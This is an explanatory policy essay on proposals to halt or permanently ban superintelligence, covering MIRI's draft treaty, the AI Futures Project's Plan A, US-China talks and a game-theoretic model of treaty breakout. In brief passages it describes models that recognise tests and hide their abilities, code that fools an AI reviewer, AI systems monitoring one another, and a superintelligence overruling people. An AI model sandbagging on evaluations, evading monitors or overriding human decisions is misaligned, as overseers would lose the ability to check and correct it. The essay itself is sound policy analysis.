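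Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medicine, along with preserving the brains of people who die until doctors can revive them. They add that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely revive these people too. Under a permanent ban, revival would depend on medical science advancing far enough without superintelligence. These alternatives make a long delay easier to accept, but they don't show that people would lose little by never building superintelligence.

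Some benefits would therefore be lost, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how long a delay is worth that loss. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, Matthew Barnett describes a model by the economist Chad Jones in which society stops AI development when further growth no longer justifies the added risk of extinction. In such a model, a permanent ban is right only if the risk never falls far enough to justify development.

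### Self-government under an aligned superintelligence

Enough progress in safety research could defeat the argument so far, but a separate argument for a permanent ban would hold even if researchers solved alignment completely.

Yampolskiy argues that even under a superintelligence that wants what is best for people, humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both". The superintelligence would make better decisions than people do, so whenever they were about to make a bad one, it would have to either let them or overrule them. He applies this to Yudkowsky's old proposal for an AI that would carry out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy objects that these wiser people would not be us, so if an AI served them, the people alive now would have to change or give way.

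Yampolskiy also quotes older warnings that the same outcome could come about more slowly. People would hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines' choices turn out better. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run without them, and switching them off would amount to suicide.

Yampolskiy's choice between protection and respect is too stark. People already let courts, central banks and doctors make decisions for them, and they still govern themselves because they can take the power back. A superintelligence that only prevented catastrophes, and stood down when told to, would leave most of politics as it is. But it would have to stand down even when it could see that people were about to do something terrible. If its designer allowed exceptions for those cases, the machine would decide when they arise.

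Whether giving up human control to a wise and kind superintelligence would be a great loss depends on what one values. Someone who cares mainly about health and happiness might gladly accept it. Someone who thinks people should run their own affairs, even badly, has a reason for a permanent ban that no discovery about alignment could remove. But a permanent ban also restricts self-government, because it is meant to bind later generations, who may disagree.

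### The argument from consent

Yudkowsky and Soares object that developers are gambling with other people's lives. Some people defend the gamble on behalf of the sick and dying, whom a superintelligence might cure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for that chance, or asked the families whether they accept the risk.

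This is a good objection to what companies are doing now, but it supports a permanent ban only if every person must consent. Somebody will always refuse, and future generations can't reply. Hardly any public decision could meet that standard. If a vote or a treaty is enough, the argument supports a conditional prohibition, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires public support before the prohibition is lifted.

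A dying patient who would take the gamble might also complain that nobody asked her about the ban. One reply is that exposing people to a danger is worse than failing to provide a possible cure. Many people accept that distinction, though it becomes harder to defend as the danger shrinks and the cure becomes more likely.

### Pessimists who would regret a permanent ban

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, but they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false choice and want people to take the time to do the job properly. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving alignment if researchers had 200 years and faced no penalty for failing.

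This disagreement has little practical effect for the next few decades, since Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares would all forbid the same thing. It would matter if somebody credibly claimed to have solved alignment. A permanent ban gives companies no reason to keep teams ready for that moment, or to lobby scientists to declare alignment solved too early. But it would forbid superintelligence even if the claim were true, and its advocates have to seek support from people who still hope to see the benefits.

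Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible, but he thinks discovering that it is would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

### Can any ban be permanent?

A ban on superintelligence may not last, even if the law calls it permanent. H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, asked in a post why people couldn't accept a world in which humans remained the dominant intelligence for more than 10,000 years. In January 2024, after discussing the post with others, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

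A permanent ban is hard to sustain because even a small yearly risk of failure compounds. If a ban has the same chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time by which it is as likely as not to have failed, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*) years.

| Chance of failure each year | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
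| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | Almost never | 14 years |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |

For a ban to have an even chance of lasting the 10,000 years that H.F. had in mind, its chance of failing each year could be no higher than about 1 in 14,000. Yudkowsky's 200 years are much easier to reach. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 13% chance of lasting that long, and a ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have an 82% chance. So a ban that is nearly certain to fail eventually could still give researchers all the time that Yudkowsky wants.

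A constant rate is a simplification. The actual rate would probably rise if computer chips and training methods kept improving, because more groups could then afford to break the ban. If the yearly chance of the ban failing began at 0.1% and grew by 5% a year, the ban would have about a 7% chance of lasting a century, compared with 90% if the rate stayed at 0.1%. The rate might instead fall as inspectors gained experience and the ban came to seem normal. It could also jump during a war or a change of government, when several countries might abandon the ban together.

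Uncertainty about the rate also matters. Suppose the yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. A ban then has about an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 years, whereas using the average rate of 0.55% would give only 0.4%. The difference arises because nearly all the bans that survive that long had the low rate from the start. For the same reason, a ban that had already lasted a century would deserve more confidence than a new one.

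The arithmetic also counts every failure of the ban as permanent. A government might discover an illegal project and shut it down before it produced anything, or the ban might lapse for a few years and then return. Even if the ban collapsed for good, disaster would follow only if someone then built a misaligned superintelligence. After a century of research, misalignment might be less likely than it is today, unless Yampolskiy is right that no amount of research will help.

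## How an international halt would work

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper includes MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles and is meant to apply worldwide. The numbers in the treaty are best guesses, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise them.

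### Who would run it

The treaty would create a coalition with two governing bodies. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check training runs and decide which research is too dangerous. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

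Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly, but it must decide by consensus, so China and the United States can each veto action against themselves. For example, the Council must approve any "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other. The Technical Body would also have to share everything it learned with both countries.

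### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty limits training compute instead:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
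- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, although the Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The treaty would assume that anyone who exceeded these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove their intent.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and less than some companies already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a low limit to leave room for error.

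By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. They have published many of these models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those copies. People could therefore keep using old models, but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Compute is easier to police than software because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which few companies can make. NVIDIA designs most of these chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think inspectors could monitor production.

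The chips also use a lot of electricity. One H100, the NVIDIA chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

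| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These targets from the draft's appendix would let inspectors reach all but the largest clusters before the owner could finish an illegal run. But the appendix conflicts with the treaty's text, which allows only 120 days to register every covered cluster. The appendix's timeline for registering the smallest clusters runs into the second year.

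Hidden clusters are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments could also trace sales records, pay people to hand over chips, and run sting operations against smugglers, who have already moved an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

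Registration shows where a chip is, but not what it is doing. The same chips can train new models or run existing ones (inference). The treaty would allow inference with existing models, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one approach is to allow only slow network cables. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. If they still couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away.

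### Why a compute limit wears out

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after one year what 3 × 10^24 achieved when the treaty began. It would match 9 × 10^24 after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 after three.

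GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations by common estimates, so within three years a legal training run would be equivalent to one that used more compute than GPT-4. The resulting model would probably be much better than GPT-4, because the methods available when the treaty began would already be better than those OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

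| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 operations are worth after three years | Years until they are worth 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10^24 | 7.4 |
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 1.3 |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could weaken the treaty with little warning.

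The threefold estimate may, however, be too high if only small training runs are legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of several major advances depends on the size of the training run. If these advances mainly help large runs, a low limit on run size would stay effective longer than the table suggests.

The limit on unregistered chips would become less effective in the same way. When the treaty began, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, it could train an equally capable model in 27 days. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so within about five years inspectors would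 need to monitor individual home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

The Technical Body could instead cut the training limit to a third every year. But after three years the limit would be below 4 × 10^22, which would forbid many small, harmless models. The only other way to keep the limits useful is to slow the improvement in methods.

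### Restrictions on research

The treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general AI systems, training methods that use chips spread across many sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal unless it also made general systems more capable.

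Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. How much this would delay progress depends on how closely progress follows effort. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, it would take 27 years instead of 2.7 for better algorithms to make a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP as effective as a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is now. But many researchers may now be duplicating one another's work, so progress might fall less than effort. If it fell only with the square root of effort, the same gain would take less than nine years.

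A government that obeyed these restrictions would want to know that its rivals did too. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some of which need years of development. The most important ones have different blind spots:

| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that employ many people | Small, loyal teams, or projects that rely on AI systems |
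| Intelligence gathering | Suspicious hiring, messages and chip rentals | Projects with few people and few chips |
| International search warrants | Notes and records of experiments | Sites that nobody suspects |
| AI review of a declared organisation's code | New training methods | Code that staff never submit, or that fools the reviewing system |
| Resident auditors and monitored work computers | Forbidden work at declared organisations | Work on private devices or at undeclared sites |
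| Review of training on registered chips | New methods used in a large training run | Research and training that both happen on hidden chips |
| Automatic checks on inference | AI systems doing forbidden research | Disguised requests, and models on hidden chips |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in capability | Secret models, and models that recognise a test and hide their abilities |

Whistleblowers are the easiest of these to start with. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

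Reviewing large training runs would help even though it can't detect research done secretly on a few hidden chips. A team that discovered a better training method this way would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it used a registered cluster, inspectors would see an unfamiliar method in the code. To avoid this, the team would have to hide enough chips for the training as well.

Small experiments are much harder to stop. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the methods. The treaty would let people keep 16 of these chips without registering them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team limited to small experiments would often not know which of its ideas would work at a larger scale.

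A secret project also needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a country may need only hidden chips. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

This undermines the original draft's assumption, made in August 2025, that inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. If models can do the research, inspectors must also check what people use them for, which would leave people with somewhat less privacy. Those checks would need to cover nearly every relevant cluster, because AI systems need relatively few chips to do research.

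### Enforcement and countries outside the treaty

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. The Council could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take these actions without the Council's permission. It would have to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges,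 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

This avoids the veto, since China could not stop the United States from acting against a secret Chinese project, or vice versa. But the attacker would judge its own evidence, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards, when the veto could protect the attacker. A mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, and lawyers have long disputed whether that right allows force against an attack that has not yet begun.

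Countries that didn't join would be subject to the same actions. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, though non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. This would give governments a reason to join, because only members could own large AI clusters. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms might not restrain a determined government, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

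The treaty also has to deal with breakout, in which a member returns to prohibited development, secretly or openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips, which shortens the response window, the time others would have to stop a breakout before it became decisive. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose most of the AI services it already uses. The draft mentions a compromise in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

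### Introducing the treaty and ending it

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, and sketch one way to build up to it. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. After jointly testing ways to verify limits, they would sign the full treaty and bring in other countries.

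Arms control has often developed gradually like this, but delay would make this treaty harder to enforce. Each year, inspectors would have more chips to find, and secret projects would have more efficient methods to use. Governments might also start building hidden data centres before any inspectors arrived.

The treaty has no end date. Its drafters suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Another possible condition is that a single, internationally monitored project build the first superintelligence. But none of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles, and either founding member could block an amendment to end the halt. The articles alone would therefore work more like a permanent ban, although the drafters intend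 a conditional one and the preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes letting AI become considerably more capable before the main pause. Its *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues, sets out the proposal as a scenario called Plan A. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

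In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before someone would otherwise have built superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries first declare their computing facilities and pause all new training while they negotiate. Development then continues under supervision until AI systems match the top human experts in 2035, and stops at that level until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

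Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin. As in MIRI's treaty, much would depend on finding the chips. Even if countries declared 99% of the world's compute, the remaining 1% could be dangerous. If the world had chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, 1% would be equivalent to 200,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in less than two hours if they were all in one place. They would be much less useful if they were scattered over thousands of small sites.

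The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that a government would not find one worth attempting. A reader objected that China would gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. That objection is reasonable if the penalties for being caught are light. The penalties therefore have to outweigh both the small chance of winning and whatever China gains from slower American progress.

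Plan A also considers a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. It expects such a pause to collapse within years or decades and the race to resume, perhaps in a more hostile world. It also argues that the longer a pause lasts, the more likely a secret project is to succeed. It proposes instead to use a limited period of cooperation to make as much progress on alignment as possible.

Much of that progress would come from AI systems. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's alignment strategy, in which developers would first use independently trained AI systems to monitor one another. They would then build honest, cooperative systems as capable as top human experts, and use vast numbers of them to find more reliable ways of making AI safe.

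MIRI's treaty is designed to stop development before that point. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be both trustworthy enough to help and capable enough to solve alignment. Systems that can do alignment research can probably also do forbidden research, so under Plan A inspectors would have to monitor inference closely from the start. But with the systems' help, researchers could get far more done in the five years from 2035 than they could alone. Plan A is the better choice if people can tell whether the AI systems' research is sound, but it is dangerous otherwise.

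The plan sets the restart for 2040 but lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo's overall view is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". An indefinite pause would face both problems that Plan A raises with Plan S, and the world would already have AI systems as capable as the best human researchers.

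## Whether an international halt could be reached and could last

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need the United States and China to sign, and by late November 2026 neither government had offered to stop developing AI. A signed agreement could later fail because a government cheats or because technical progress leaves the others too little time to respond to cheating.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

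Donald Trump's administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so its statements about SI usually concern today's systems as well as future ones. On 24 September 2026, the day he received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

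The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

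Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The dialogue sets no limits on AI development and includes no verification, such as chip declarations or inspections.

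Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding covers only military uses of AI, so even if both countries keep to it, it does not limit how capable anyone may make AI.

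Trump's remarks that week were mixed. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump saying at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He also said that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt would almost certainly do that, because much of the value of AI companies rests on what investors expect them to build next.

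China has publicly expressed more support for international AI rules than the United States has. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In 2025 he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules for AI, while the United States rejected regulation by international bodies, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. But Xi did not offer to stop developing AI in either statement, and "human control" could mean anything from banning superintelligence to having a person approve each missile launch.

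The dispute over chips makes a halt harder to negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) think this closed a loophole that had let China use billions of dollars' worth of them. China objected. A halt proposed while the United States is ahead and restricting Chinese access to chips could look to Beijing like a way to make the American lead permanent. Washington worries that China would use the time to catch up. The restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged, and those would be harder for outsiders to count.

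American politics may shift before Chinese policy does. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as Sanders and Casar had hoped when they proposed their ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and a president willing to negotiate it.

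### What polls show

Polls generally find more support for a halt than politicians have offered, but the results depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, then asked whether they supported one. Between 58% and 61% did, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about a pause in more neutral terms that year and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

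Stronger measures also get majority support in polls. In January 2025 a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 60% of Britons favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional one. Many people who work at AI companies could also agree that nobody should build a superhuman system before it is safe, since they expect to make it safe.

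Campaign groups commissioned both of the later polls, and all four predate the incidents of 2026. The polls show that a politician could support a prohibition without seeming eccentric. They don't show whether voters would still want one if China stayed out or if it made their pensions fall, or how many people would change their vote over it.

### What inspectors could see and what cheats could gain

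Governments are more likely to keep an agreement if others can detect violations and can respond before the violator gains much. Past agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer differ greatly on both counts.

The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, and a 1987 treaty added inspectors on the ground. The two countries also had little to gain by cheating, because a few hidden missiles hardly mattered when they already had thousands of warheads. A country with no nuclear weapons has much more to gain. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

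The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation founded around 1973. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

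Biological weapons are hard to inspect because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet case is discouraging because the country cheated for a doubtful gain, when it already had enough nuclear weapons to deter anyone. The case also counts against relying on whistleblowers, since the programme, despite its size, ran for about fifteen years before a scientist as senior as Pasechnik defected.

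The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made them, substitutes soon became available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating mainly saved money, and it left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The violation was detected years late, but it caused only a short delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

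| Restricted activity | What outsiders can inspect | What a cheat gains | Damage if they notice years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building extra nuclear missiles | Large weapons and factories | Little, if both sides have thousands | Usually small |
| Building a first nuclear weapon | Declared nuclear material; hidden sites are harder | A lasting deterrent | Hard to reverse |
| Making biological weapons | Very little, because civilian equipment looks the same | A weapon of uncertain military use | Potentially large |
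| Making ozone-destroying chemicals | Factories, trade and the atmosphere | Lower costs | Small |
| Training AI on large clusters | Chips, power use and buildings | Possibly a decisive lead | Possibly irreversible |
| AI research on a few hidden chips | Very little | Better methods for a later training run | Depends on how many chips the cheat can use |

A halt on AI would have to police large training runs, which like missiles are relatively easy to detect, as well as research, which is easier to hide and so closer to biological weapons work. A country could also gain more by cheating than in any of the older cases. This makes it more worrying that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, although MIRI's proposed treaty would at least have inspectors, which the convention lacks.

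Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security (cited in Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Under a halt, an inspector who can check what a data centre is training might also learn about the military work it does.

Whether a government would cheat on a halt also depends on what it believes about alignment. If the pessimists are right, a government that secretly builds superintelligence gains nothing, because the system will kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, but one that thought its own scientists could control the system would have a very strong reason.

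### How the time to respond shrinks

Even a halt that everyone obeys may become harder to enforce over time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this might happen, using assumed scenario values, several of them from the AI Futures Project, rather than estimates of what the United States or China could do.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They pause together when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The argument then goes as follows:

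1. The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge developed by the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, and at first it provides 81% of the follower's progress.
2. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, and slows down. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, not six.
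3. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months.
4. The leader has to discover the breakout and restart its own development before the follower draws level. The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.
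5. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to catch a breakout in time. Eventually that monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement.

If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of that gap each month, the follower takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months to catch up. When diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, *δG*/*a* is 4, and catching up takes about twice as long as the follower's original lag.

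Gan then assigns a value to each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race, which is what happens if the breakout is caught in time. If the chance of being caught is 32%, a breakout is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, which is about 2.5, the same as complying.

If monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m*, so a rate above 0.056 would cost each country more than it gains. At that maximum rate, a 32% chance requires a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that enough monitoring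 would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

Changing the assumptions moves the date considerably:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
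| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a breakout is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which gives them less reason to cheat and makes them willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that it would end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.

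All these dates fall well short of Plan A's five-year pause, and even further short of the decades some pessimists want. But in the model, the window shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing. A treaty that also stopped countries from adding chips would remove the main cause, although secret improvements in training methods could still shorten the window. Anyone who wants a long halt therefore has a strong reason to limit the total number of chips as well as what people do with them.

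In the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks one successful breakout could end humanity would want a much higher chance of detection. By Gan's formula, cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

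The model also relies on the leader deterring cheating by threatening to restart its own development and join a race. Pessimists would struggle to make that threat credibly. In his main example, Gan gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in the scenario he uses for the rest of the paper, the chance is 80%. At 80%, the leader would prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat isn't credible and more monitoring doesn't help. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so cooperation can be sustained, but only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A leader that thought racing would be fatal whatever happened could never make the threat credibly, and would need other penalties, such as the sanctions and military strikes in MIRI's draft.

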